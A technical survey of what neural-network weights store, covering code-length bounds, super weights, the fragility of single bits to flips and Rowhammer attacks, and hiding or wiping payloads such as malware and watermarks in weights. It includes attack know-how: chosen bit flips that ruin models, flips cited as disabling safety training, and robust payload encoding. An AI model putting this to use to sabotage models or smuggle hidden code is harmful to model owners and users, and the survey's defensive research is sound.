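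Larger models had shorter codes at the same loss. Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of their smallest model as the target, and the code needed to reach it shrank as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, up to a billion on web text. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target after fewer corrections from the teacher. Ensembles, which averaged the predictions of up to eight models, showed the same pattern.

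Adding parameters to a network can shorten the description of what it has learned, even though each one can add 16 bits to the file. Some of this advantage may come from the extra computation a larger model does during decoding. Qiu and colleagues think a small model might also get a shorter code if a larger one helped encode its training data.

Code length also distinguishes learnable structure from noise. After one pass through 5 billion tokens, the codes were short for random strings and for endlessly repeated ones, longer for images and longest for text. Random strings have the highest entropy, but a model learns almost nothing about them in a single pass. Morris and colleagues' models stored 3.5 bits per parameter of such strings because they were trained on the same ones repeatedly.

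The requential code describes the student, which only approximates a normally trained network, so in that sense the compression is lossy. The code's length is also only an upper limit. It keeps growing throughout training, even if the network forgets some of what it learned, and nobody yet knows how to remove the forgotten information from the code.

### From short codes to guarantees

A short description limits overfitting because few networks can be described so briefly. Codes of 10 bits can describe only about a thousand networks, so there is very little chance that any of them would fit a large data set by luck. The bound that Wilson cites expresses this as a formula for independent examples. Text needs a different formula because neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

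Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, proved such a bound. With high probability, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C)

plus any loss caused by rounding the weights. V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is the length of the code, in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens.

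Their worked example assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a code of 3 bits per parameter, and 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes C about 1/9. When the training loss is about 2, the bound allows a gap of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The guaranteed loss of 3.8 is far better than the 10.8 from random guessing, but a gap of 1.8 nats multiplies perplexity by six. With a code of 1 bit per parameter and no rounding, the same formula allows a gap of about 0.7 nats.

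Qiu and colleagues used their measured code lengths in this bound. For compute-optimal models, the bound was tighter than one that assumed lossless 4-bit quantisation, and it tightened further as the models grew. For a character-level model with 247 million parameters, it guaranteed a gap of at most 0.26 nats. The bound also predicted overfitting when a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, and was tightest after about one pass.

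The guarantee covers only fresh next tokens that follow passages from the training data, not entirely new documents. Finzi and colleagues explain that bounds for whole documents require compressing models more than a hundredfold, which ruins their performance. The true generalisation gap is also extremely small when a model sees its data about once, so even the improved bounds leave most of this success unexplained. Testing on unseen text estimates the loss far more accurately, so a bound is useful mainly for explaining why a model generalises.

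Researchers dispute whether it explains anything. Yang and colleagues note disagreement about applying Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to over-parameterised networks. Their image experiments give the razor some support, since the regret had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the error on new data. But a requential code is short only for a receiver who already has the right architecture and training rule, and people chose these because they work well. This is Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the code.

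### The local learning coefficient

Description length also depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, because a weight whose exact value hardly matters needs few bits. The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, it runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on the weight, λ is zero. Reducing the allowed error to a sixteenth therefore takes 2 more bits of precision for w², 1 more for w⁴ and none for the irrelevant weight. The Hessian does not distinguish the last two cases, because w⁴ and a constant both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0. A network with N weights that all behave like w² has λ = N/2, and redundancy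 lowers λ.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that some two-part code for n examples exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n, apart from smaller terms. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can match the true distribution of the data exactly. They then argue less formally that rounding should follow the same rule, so that a network with N weights needs about (λ/N) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε. This is not guaranteed, because the argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with that of the low-loss region, and a cell can have a smaller volume than a long, thin region and still extend outside it.

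They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many points during training. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they estimated λ from the average rise in loss at randomly sampled weight settings near the trained ones. They also found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value, a limit equivalent to a 65% rise in perplexity. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Later versions had a higher estimated λ and needed finer rounding.

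The fit supports λ as a practical measure of compressibility but is weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the experiment found a straight line for the number of levels itself. Both quantities also grew during training, as many others do, and the fits leave out some saved versions. An estimate of λ measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights, so some relation to rounding was to be expected. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings and that the true values for large transformers are unknown.

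### Six sizes for an 8-billion-parameter model

The measures give very different sizes for the same model. The lossless figure assumes that weights follow a bell curve, and it slightly underestimates the size of real models.

| Measure | Bits per parameter | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 file | 16 | 16 GB | Storage space |
| Lossless coding | 10.5 | 10.5 GB | Bits needed to restore every weight exactly |
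| 4-bit rounding | 4 | 4 GB plus scales | Storage that keeps average performance nearly unchanged |
| Random-string capacity | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | Arbitrary data that training can store |
| Capacity for facts, 1,000 appearances each | 2 | 2 GB | Facts that the model can recall |
| Requential code, if compute-optimal | About 1 | About 1 GB | Bits needed to rebuild a similar model by training |

The sizes in the first three rows would be nearly the same for an untrained network, so they don't depend on what the network has learned.

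The capacity of 3.6 gigabytes is close to the size of the 4-bit file, but this is probably a coincidence. The capacity is a limit for random data seen many times, and nobody has measured how much of it a large language model uses. A 4-bit file also may not preserve all the information that would fit in it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models held only 2 bits per parameter, yet they lost about two thirds of their facts when rounded to 4 bits.

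The figure of 1 gigabyte is extrapolated from models with up to a billion parameters and assumes 160 billion training tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 94 times as many, so its code would presumably be longer. The code also wouldn't save any memory when the model runs, because the receiver has to repeat the student's training to decode it, and then has all 8 billion weights in memory again.

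## Single weights and bits that cannot be changed safely

A language model that still works after losing half its weights may depend completely on a single remaining weight. Averages such as bits per weight don't show this, because redundancy varies greatly between individual weights and bits.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero. They measured accuracy as the average over seven tests, on which guessing would score about 29%.

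| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The same, with its main effect restored by hand | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Without its super weight, Llama-7B shifts probability to very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. The damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

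Ordinary compression methods rarely have this problem. A super weight is large and multiplies a large input, so both magnitude pruning and Wanda would normally keep it. AWQ multiplies the super weight in Llama-7B by 12 before rounding.

### How one weight produces a huge activation

Super weights are in the down-projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, usually early in the network. The super weight multiplies an unusually large hidden value in that layer, producing an output far larger than those around it, called a massive activation. Later layers add to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, so the massive activation remains through most of the network. Deleting the super weight shrank this activation by 75%.

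Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the process back one step further and found that a single input to the layer triggers it. In Llama-3.2-1B, this input was 8.8 for the affected token, while all the others were below 2 in absolute value. The resulting activation was about 400. The hidden value and its gate both grow in proportion to the trigger, so doubling a large trigger roughly quadruples the output. Nearly all of this output passes through one column of the down-projection. Mao and colleagues confirmed the trigger in six models.

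Later layers use the huge activation as a constant. It almost always appears on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Each layer first divides its input by the input's overall size, which leaves a few dominant entries and shrinks the rest almost to zero. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the affected tokens then look nearly identical to the next layer and work like extra parameters. Many attention heads use them as an "attention sink", a default place to direct attention. (Mao and colleagues dispute one step in Sun and colleagues' account of how the activation arises, an approximation that held in only one of their six models, but not this later role.)

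The constant explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and restored the huge activation by hand, the model regained about two fifths of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores matched their original values to two decimal places, which is odd for a model with a perplexity of 721 and could be an error in the table.

This dependence seems to be a by-product of design and training. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing how they normalise their values. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, while perplexity went from 10.1 to between 9.8 and 10.0. Attention sinks remained, so a model can evidently form them without the huge activation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that the activation causes the sinks, which may still be true of ordinary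 models. Future work could test whether the modified models also lack super weights.

Which channels carry the huge activations also depends on the random seed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds. No channel was among the three largest in more than one run. In the one run followed over time, the largest channels had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

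Whole experts can also be critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on a very small set of them. Removing 70% of the experts for a narrow task, as in the smart-home experiment, presumably works only if those experts are kept.

### Important weights and trainable weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested whether training only these few important weights is an efficient way to adapt a model. They first repeated the deletion experiment. In five models, deleting the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed raised perplexity from below 14 to more than 3,500. In five others, deleting two very large weights had no measurable effect.

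The second set of tests is weak evidence for Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is not universal. They chose the weights for those tests by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for the activations that super weights produce. One of the five unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues found a huge activation that depends on a single column. That model may well have a super weight that ranking by size missed.

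The training experiment gave a clearer result. OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60.7% on a set of school science questions before training. Training only its 100 top-ranked weights lowered the score to 25.3%, about what guessing would give, and training the top 8,192 did no better. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised the score to 64.2%, though Subramanian and colleagues ran this control only once. LoRA, which changes whole matrices together, reached 66.9%.

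A model can therefore depend on a weight that is not useful to train, because deleting a weight can raise the loss a lot even when adjusting it cannot lower the loss. Suppose the loss is 50(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0.8)², and both weights are 1. Deleting w₁ (setting it to 0) raises the loss by 50, but w₁ is already at its best value, so training it gains nothing, and a careless step of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.5. Deleting w₂ raises the loss by only 0.6, yet w₂ is the only weight whose training can lower the loss.

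The collapse in accuracy shows how easily training can break these weights, but it does not prove that super weights are untrainable. No model on Yu and colleagues' list has more than six super weights, so a group of 100 or 8,192 must consist mostly of other weights. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which changed the selected weights by 8% on average and some by as much as 31%. With small enough steps, accuracy would have stayed near 60.7%, and gentler training might still bring a small gain.

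### Sixteen bits of very different importance

Hardware faults and attacks can change a weight by flipping one of its stored bits. BF16 adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so a weight of 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) has a stored exponent of 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits changes the stored exponent to 249 and the weight to 2¹²².

| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
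| Last mantissa bit | 0.01575 | 0.8% larger |
| First mantissa bit | 0.0234 | 50% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 | Reversed |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 | Halved |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.25 | 16 times as large |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 8.5 × 10⁻²² | Practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹²⁸ times as large |

Flipping a weight's second-highest exponent bit amounts to pruning the weight, which a network usually tolerates, but flipping the highest from 0 to 1 is usually disastrous. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in absolute value, so almost every BF16 weight has one bit among its sixteen whose flip would usually be disastrous.

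Other formats limit the damage. In FP16 the same flip multiplies the weight by only 65,536, which gives 1,024. A flip moves an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight that shares its scale. FP32 has the same exponent as BF16, but the dangerous bit is one of 32 instead of one of 16, so a random flip is half as likely to hit it. This agrees with *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), which found that models recovered best from random flips in integers, then FP16, then FP32, and worst in BF16.

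### Random corruption is usually harmless

Huang and colleagues flipped single random bits in three FP16 language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Flipping a bit in a weight while the model processed the prompt lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9% on school science questions, and from 42.4% to 38.2% on programming tasks. Mixture-of-experts models were less affected by these flips, since a damaged expert does no harm unless the model uses it.

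These averages mix many harmless flips with a few that ruin the model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) examined the rare failures. They stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per run. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 runs (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. Most of the other runs stayed near normal.

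Four larger models collapsed in 0.1% to 3.4% of their runs, with 1,000 runs per model. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest, collapsed most often, so a larger model was not always safer. It still worked in 96.6% of its runs, even though each run flipped about 15.7 million bits.

If the weights follow a bell curve, flips at this rate change the weight vector by about 8% of its length, which is less than rounding to 4 bits changes it. But rounding moves nearly every weight a little, while these flips move about one weight in 400, sometimes by as much as the largest weight in its row, so the outcome depends on which weights they hit. Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses in OPT-125M to single flips in weights that multiply an outlier channel. That channel reached a value of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2, so changing one of its weights caused an output error some 30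 times as large as the same change would cause in a neighbouring channel.

### One chosen bit

Random tests reveal little about deliberate attacks. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) showed in *SBFA* that flipping one chosen bit can ruin current models. They tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in BF16. The models answered 53% to 77% of a sample of exam questions correctly before the flip and none correctly afterwards. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

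The changed weight was still within the range of the other weights in its layer. Guo and colleagues identified 40 such bits in Qwen3-14B, which has about 237 billion bits. If there were no others, a random flip would hit one about once in six billion tries, so even a very large random test would probably miss them.

An attacker also has to make the chosen bit flip in a real machine. Rowhammer attacks do this by accessing nearby memory cells so often that the bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) used such an attack on an NVIDIA graphics processor to lower the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Liu and Chen point out that these attacks can flip only a sparse set of bits in vulnerable locations, which makes any particular bit harder to reach. Bit flips can also make a model less safe, and *LM-Fix* (2025) cites attacks that disabled a model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips.

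### Checks, error correction and range limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common code adds 8 bits to every 64, which lets the hardware repair any single flipped bit in that group and detect any two. It works well against isolated accidental flips, but Huang and colleagues note that some processors and on-chip memories lack full protection. It also does not rule out deliberate attacks. *GPUThor* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on GPUs with error-correcting memory.

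Checksums can catch errors in the arithmetic. If a layer multiplies several inputs by the same weights, the sum of the outputs must equal the output for the summed inputs. Huang and colleagues propose checking this only in the most fragile layers, including the down-projections. That covers about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and, by their measure, prevents 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss. They estimated the computational overhead from the number of operations and did not time it.

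This form of the check cannot detect a weight that is already wrong in memory, because both sides of the comparison use the same stored weights and so contain the same error. Huang and colleagues also proposed generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This caught 82% of harmful errors in the calculations and delayed the first token by 3.4%, but it would also miss a damaged weight, because the same error would affect both runs.

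Detecting a damaged weight requires a reference from before the damage. *LM-Fix*, a system that monitors a running model's integrity, detected up to 99% of single-bit flips and slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%.

Range limits reject or clip values that are too large to be genuine. They would easily catch a weight of 5 × 10³⁶, but not the bit flips that Guo and colleagues chose, which keep values within the normal range. Limits on activations must also allow the huge activations that the model needs.

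Integer arithmetic has a built-in range limit. Huang and colleagues used 8-bit integers for the down-projections of Phi-3.5-mini. On the science questions, this raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0% under random calculation errors, but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.4% without errors. The protection is mainly against accidental errors, since Guo and colleagues could still push 8-bit models below chance in 11 of 14 tests by flipping one chosen bit.

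### Spreading importance by rotation

Liu and Chen's defence rotates each layer's inputs and weights, as QuaRot does for quantisation, so that no single weight multiplies all of an outlier. They compared it with QuaRot and two other defences: FaR, which reroutes vulnerable connections, and RADAR, which checks groups of weights and suppresses those that fail. The comparison covered random bit flips and flips chosen to do as much damage as possible.

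| Defence | Collapses in 1,000 random runs (Qwen2.5-7B) | Chosen flips before collapse (eight models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 0 | At most 46 |
| RADAR | 1,000 | At most 100 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 40 to over 100 |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | 0 | 79 to over 100 |

FaR appeared to protect models completely against random errors, but every model that used it collapsed within 46 chosen flips. RADAR failed every random run because so many groups contained errors that it suppressed much of the model. Both rotations did well on both tests, and five of the eight models did not collapse within 100 chosen flips under either rotation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotation in general, and Liu and Chen's version seems to add protection mainly in the three smallest models.

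Their rotation takes 0.1% to 0.6% more storage. It slows prompt processing by 5% to 14% and token generation by 0.5% to 10%.

Even for random errors, seeing no collapse in 1,000 runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true collapse rate is below about 0.3%. The chosen flips came from one search method, and a better method might need fewer flips. The tests covered only the 8-bit weights of the linear layers and left out the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the scales, even though one flip in a scale changes every weight that shares it.

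## Hiding data in weights and wiping it out

If a network works almost as well with many of its bits changed, someone can use those bits to store unrelated data, called a payload. Someone else can overwrite the same bits. Whether the payload lasts therefore depends on whether wiping it harms the network more than hiding it did.

### The argument and the obvious objection

The argument that weights can carry a payload has three steps.

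1. *Some bits of a trained network hardly affect its behaviour.* Engineers round away the last mantissa bits of every weight with little harm.
2. *All these bits together can take any values.* This does not follow from the first step alone, because many harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. They rarely do, because a payload has nothing to do with the steep directions of the loss, so its effects on a neuron's output mostly cancel, as rounding errors do.
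3. *Somebody can choose values that spell out a message.* A recipient who knows where to look can read it, and everyone else can use the network as normal.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) raised an early objection to hiding data in weights. If the low-order bits don't matter, a model's owner can replace them with random noise. This destroys any message in them without lowering accuracy, even if the owner doesn't suspect there is one.

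The objection is decisive if the payload sits only in bits the owner thinks to wipe. A sender can get round it by hiding the payload in a part of the model that the owner leaves alone, or by encoding the payload so robustly that any noise strong enough to destroy it would also ruin the network.

### Leaked data, watermarks and malware

Song and colleagues were worried about companies that train a model on private data with somebody else's software. The software's author sees neither the data nor the training, but later gets access to the finished model. In one test, a text classifier stored 70% of its 10,000 training documents in the low-order bits of its weights, with no loss of accuracy. Another attack needed only the model's answers to specially made inputs. Song and colleagues used it to reconstruct 17 of the face photographs used to train a classifier that told men from women, which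 lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposed a legitimate use for hidden data. A watermark is a short hidden message that lets developers prove that a copied model is theirs. The paper's watermark did not impair the network's performance, and it remained complete after fine-tuning and after 65% of the parameters were pruned.

Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, describe three later demonstrations of hidden malware. StegoNet (2020) tried several ways of placing malware in image networks. EvilModel (2021) mainly used low-order bits and filled up to 48.5% of a model's file. MaleficNet (2022) spread each payload over many weights and added error correction, so that moderate noise, fine-tuning or pruning no longer destroyed it. Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*,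 cite an EvilModel test that put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image network. Performance fell by about 1%, and none of the antivirus programs tested detected the malware.

A computer only multiplies and adds the weights in a file, so malware hidden there does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it. Wood and Stringer note that real attacks through shared models have so far typically hidden the malicious code in files separate from the weights, so refusing to run code that arrives with a model is still the more urgent precaution.

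### Four properties that conflict

Agrawal and colleagues list three properties that matter for hidden data of any kind: how much fits, whether people notice it, and whether it withstands attempts to disrupt it. For a network, the second property has two parts, which makes four:

- capacity, the number of payload bits the model can hold
- unchanged behaviour, so that users see no drop in performance
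- statistical invisibility, meaning that no test on the weights can tell the altered model from a clean one
- survival of later changes, such as rounding, fine-tuning or deliberate wiping.

Improving one of these usually makes another worse. Overwriting more bits per weight raises capacity, but accuracy eventually collapses. Repeating each payload bit in many places helps it survive but uses up capacity. Song and colleagues also tried storing data in the sizes or signs of the weights instead of their low-order bits. Using the sizes visibly distorted the usual bell curve of the weights. Using the signs crowded the weights around zero and, in the worst case, lowered a face-recognition network's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

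An encrypted payload is hard to spot in the low-order bits of a model's weights because both look random. But Gilkarov and Dubin cite their own earlier work, in which classifiers learned to recognise models with altered low-order bits. An inspector could also detect a payload without statistics if the sender hid it in the last 16 bits of each weight in a model converted from BF16 to FP32, because those bits should all be zero.

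### How much room the low-order bits offer

To measure how much data weights can hide, Agrawal and colleagues overwrote the low-order bits of every weight with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They tested ten kinds of model, all trained to sort malware into ten families, and could overwrite between 19 and 27 of the 32 bits in each weight before accuracy fell by 1%.

The figure of 27 comes from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. The figure is hard to believe because FP32 has only 23 mantissa bits. Overwriting 27 bits would also randomise the lower half of the exponent, which could change a weight by a factor of up to 65,536. The neural networks had room for 19 to 25 bits. Overwriting 25 bits still randomises two exponent bits and leaves little more than a weight's sign and rough size.

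The amount of data one can hide also depends on which weights one overwrites. In InceptionV3, an image network, the layers that Agrawal and colleagues had retrained for the malware task could hold 25 hidden bits per weight, while the layers kept from its original training could hold 14. The retrained layers had about two million weights for a ten-class task, so they probably had much more precision than they needed.

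Results were similar overall on a harder task. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, set the low-order bits to zero in nine image networks that distinguish a thousand classes. They could clear 18 to 24 bits per weight within the same 1% limit. They could clear 20 in InceptionV3, well above the 14 that Agrawal and colleagues found for its original layers. The cause of this gap is unclear because the two studies used different tasks and changed the bits in different ways. Both studies measured only average accuracy.

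Most of this space for hidden data disappears in smaller number formats. BF16 is FP32 without its last 16 bits, so 18 to 25 spare bits per weight become 2 to 9. The upper end is doubtful for language models, because BF16 has only seven mantissa bits. Three bits per weight is a more cautious assumption, since the last three mantissa bits hardly affect a weight's value. A model with 8 billion weights would then have room for 3 gigabytes of hidden data, compared with 19 gigabytes in FP32 at 19 bits per weight.

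A 4-bit format has almost no spare bits to overwrite. Storing a payload in the lowest bit would move about half the weights by a whole rounding step. If the weights follow a bell curve and every 128 of them share a scale, this raises the total error from about 12% of the weight vector's length to about 30%, slightly more than rounding to 3 bits would cause. Only the scales have low-order bits to spare, and there is one scale for every 128 weights. Compression therefore also leaves less room for hidden data, because it removes the redundancy that a payload needs.

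### Fragile payloads and spread payloads

A payload hidden in low-order bits is fragile because each payload bit depends on a single stored bit. The sender can instead spread each payload bit over many weights by shifting each weight slightly according to a secret pattern. The recipient then reads the bit from all of those weights together, so no single weight matters much.

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, compared the two approaches directly. They hid a payload in the low-order bits of one copy of a language model and spread each bit of a payload across 1,024 weights in another copy. They then rounded all the weights in both copies and set the lowest remaining bit to zero. They repeated the test at eight levels of rounding for each of 13 combinations of model and training text, 104 settings in all.

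Once zeroing reached the level where the low-order payload was stored, about half of that payload's bits came out wrong, which is no better than guessing. The spread payload had no errors in any of the 104 settings. Zeroing barely affected the model's performance, changing perplexity by less than 0.02%. In the three combinations that used a BF16 model, the low-order payload was unreadable even before zeroing, because BF16 could not store such small differences.

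The test has two limitations. The low-order payload occupied only seven weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about large payloads. The zeroing also made only small changes to the weights. Its coarsest steps were around 0.0001, while a 4-bit grid may have steps of 0.02.

Spreading each payload bit over 1,024 weights greatly reduces capacity. If no two payload bits share a weight, a model with 8 billion weights has room for 8 billion / 1,024 ≈ 7.8 million bits. The table compares this with the capacity of low-order bits and neuron order, which can also carry data.

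| Where the payload is | Room in a model with 8 billion weights | After the low-order bits are zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits in FP32, 19 per weight | 19 GB | Destroyed |
| Low-order bits in BF16, 3 per weight | 3 GB | Destroyed |
| Spread over 1,024 weights per bit | 1 MB | Intact |
| Order of the neurons (Llama 3 8B) | 0.7 MB | Probably destroyed |

The last entry is an inference. Wood and Stringer say that their method of storing data in the neuron order does not survive quantisation or pruning, because the recipient needs the exact weights to work out the order.

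### What it costs to survive rounding

Suppose a developer marks a model by shifting 1,024 weights by 0.0005 each, some up and some down in a secret pattern, and keeps a copy of the original weights. Somebody then rounds the weights to a grid with steps of 0.02. The rounding error in each weight is typically 0.0058, more than ten times the shift, so nobody can detect the mark from any single weight.

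The shifts, however, add up along the pattern to 1,024 × 0.0005 = 0.51. The rounding errors have random signs relative to the pattern, so they add up to only about 0.0058 × √1,024 = 0.18, and the developer can still detect the mark. With 100 weights instead of 1,024, the shifts would add up to 0.05 and the errors to about 0.06, and the mark would be lost. A shift half as large needs four times as many weights to be detected as reliably. Fine-tuning has a similar effect to rounding if its changes are unrelated to the pattern.

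The same arithmetic weakens the objection that wiping hidden data is as easy as hiding it. To mask a sum of 0.51, an owner who doesn't know the pattern would need to add noise of about 0.016 to every weight, 32 times the shift that hid the data.

Gilkarov and Dubin's measurements are consistent with this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 barely reduced the accuracy of their image networks, but it didn't destroy MaleficNet's spread payloads. At 0.001, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 80.8% to 48.8%. The payloads became unreadable only at 0.1, when all the image networks were only guessing.

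Rounding doesn't reliably erase hidden data either. *LineageMark* (2026) describes a method that put four ownership watermarks into OPT-1.3B, a small language model. All four remained fully readable after 8-bit rounding, and more than 90% of each was still readable after 4-bit rounding. The watermarks also survived five kinds of fine-tuning without an error, but only LoRA tested them against changes to the weight matrices. Three of the others train only extra inputs to the model, and the fourth trains only its bias terms.

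*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports watermarks that survived even coarser rounding of a model's attention weights. They remained readable down to 2 bits with plain rounding or GPTQ, and down to 3 bits with SpinQuant. Plain rounding of a whole model to 2 bits usually ruins it, so anyone who tried to remove such a watermark this way might ruin the model before erasing the watermark.

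A watermark can tolerate more errors than a hidden file. If 29 of a watermark's 32 bits are right, the owner has a strong case, since a random string would match that well only about once in 780,000 tries. A compressed or encrypted file with three wrong bits in every 32 is normally useless, so the sender has to add error correction, which takes up still more of the small capacity that spreading leaves.

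### Reordering the weights

The owner can scramble the payload with almost no effect on the network by reordering the neurons. In exact arithmetic, the reordered network computes the same function, but a recipient who looks for the payload in the old positions finds unrelated weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, moving all of them to new positions changes the weight vector by about 141% of its length, compared with 12% for 4-bit rounding.

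Two groups proposed this defence in 2025. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues applied it to simpler networks in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, and Gilkarov and Dubin extended it to a language model with their method, NeuPerm. NeuPerm made MaleficNet's payloads unreadable in four image networks and in Llama-3.2-1B. But it reordered only the attention heads and the hidden units inside each layer, which moved about 60% of the language model's weights. The rest, including the embedding table, stayed in place.

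To test what this gap means in practice, Wood and Stringer hid payloads in TinyLlama, each in a single weight matrix. They used three existing techniques, which store data in low-order bits, in signs or with MaleficNet's spread code. NeuPerm removed every payload from the feed-forward layers but none from the embedding table. In the attention layers it removed between 77% and 98%, depending on the technique and the size of the payload.

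The failures in attention happened by chance. TinyLlama's attention heads form four groups, and the heads within each group have to move together. Randomly reordering the groups leaves any given group in place a quarter of the time, and a small payload that lies entirely within that group then survives. Llama 3.3 70B has eight groups, so the risk would still be one in eight.

Wood and Stringer closed both gaps. They also reordered the list of numbers that represents each token, which affects every weight matrix in the model, and they used only orders that move every number to a new place. This removed every payload in every trial. The method also removed a payload stored in the neuron order itself. They filled the 714 kilobytes available in Mistral 7B with an animated image, recovered it perfectly, then reordered the model and confirmed that the image was gone.

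The side effects come only from rounding during the calculations. The table compares the worst of five random reorderings with the mildest 8-bit quantisation that Wood and Stringer tested. The divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original model's, so lower is better.

| Model | Change | Same top prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Reordering | 98.7% | 0.0006 |
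| TinyLlama | Mild 8-bit rounding | 97.6% | 0.0021 |
| Mistral 7B | Reordering | 98.6% | 0.0019 |
| Mistral 7B | Mild 8-bit rounding | 98.4% | 0.0010 |

Reordering affected the small model less than mild quantisation did, and affected the larger one about as much. In GPT-OSS-20B, the top prediction stayed the same at 97.1% of positions.

Wiping is also more dependable than detection, because an owner who reorders the neurons in every downloaded model doesn't need to know which models carried a payload. Anyone with a trusted original can compare the files, but without one, the payload may be undetectable. As far as Wood and Stringer know, training doesn't favour any particular order of the neurons, so an order that encodes an encrypted message looks like any other. They show that if the sender uses a suitable secret key, the order gives no evidence that a message exists.

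### Limits of wiping

To reorder the weights, the owner has to know the model's architecture, because every matrix that takes a reordered list as input has to change to match. GPT-OSS has bias terms that the general method doesn't fully cover, so Wood and Stringer had to reorder its experts and some of its attention heads as well. Gilkarov and Dubin add that an attacker could choose an unusual architecture with fewer symmetries. The owner must also be able to open the weight file without running any code that came with it, because malicious code could run before the wipe.

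The perfect success rate applies to payloads whose designers did not plan for complete reordering. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies whether one can restore the original order of a network's neurons without a record of how they were shuffled, even if the weights have also become noisy. Where this is possible, a recipient could undo the reordering before reading the payload.

Reordering also disrupts ownership watermarks, so developers have a legitimate reason to want methods that withstand it. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) propose one. The same technique could presumably protect somebody else's payload too, so owners may do better to combine reordering with quantisation or noise in the low-order bits than to rely on one method.

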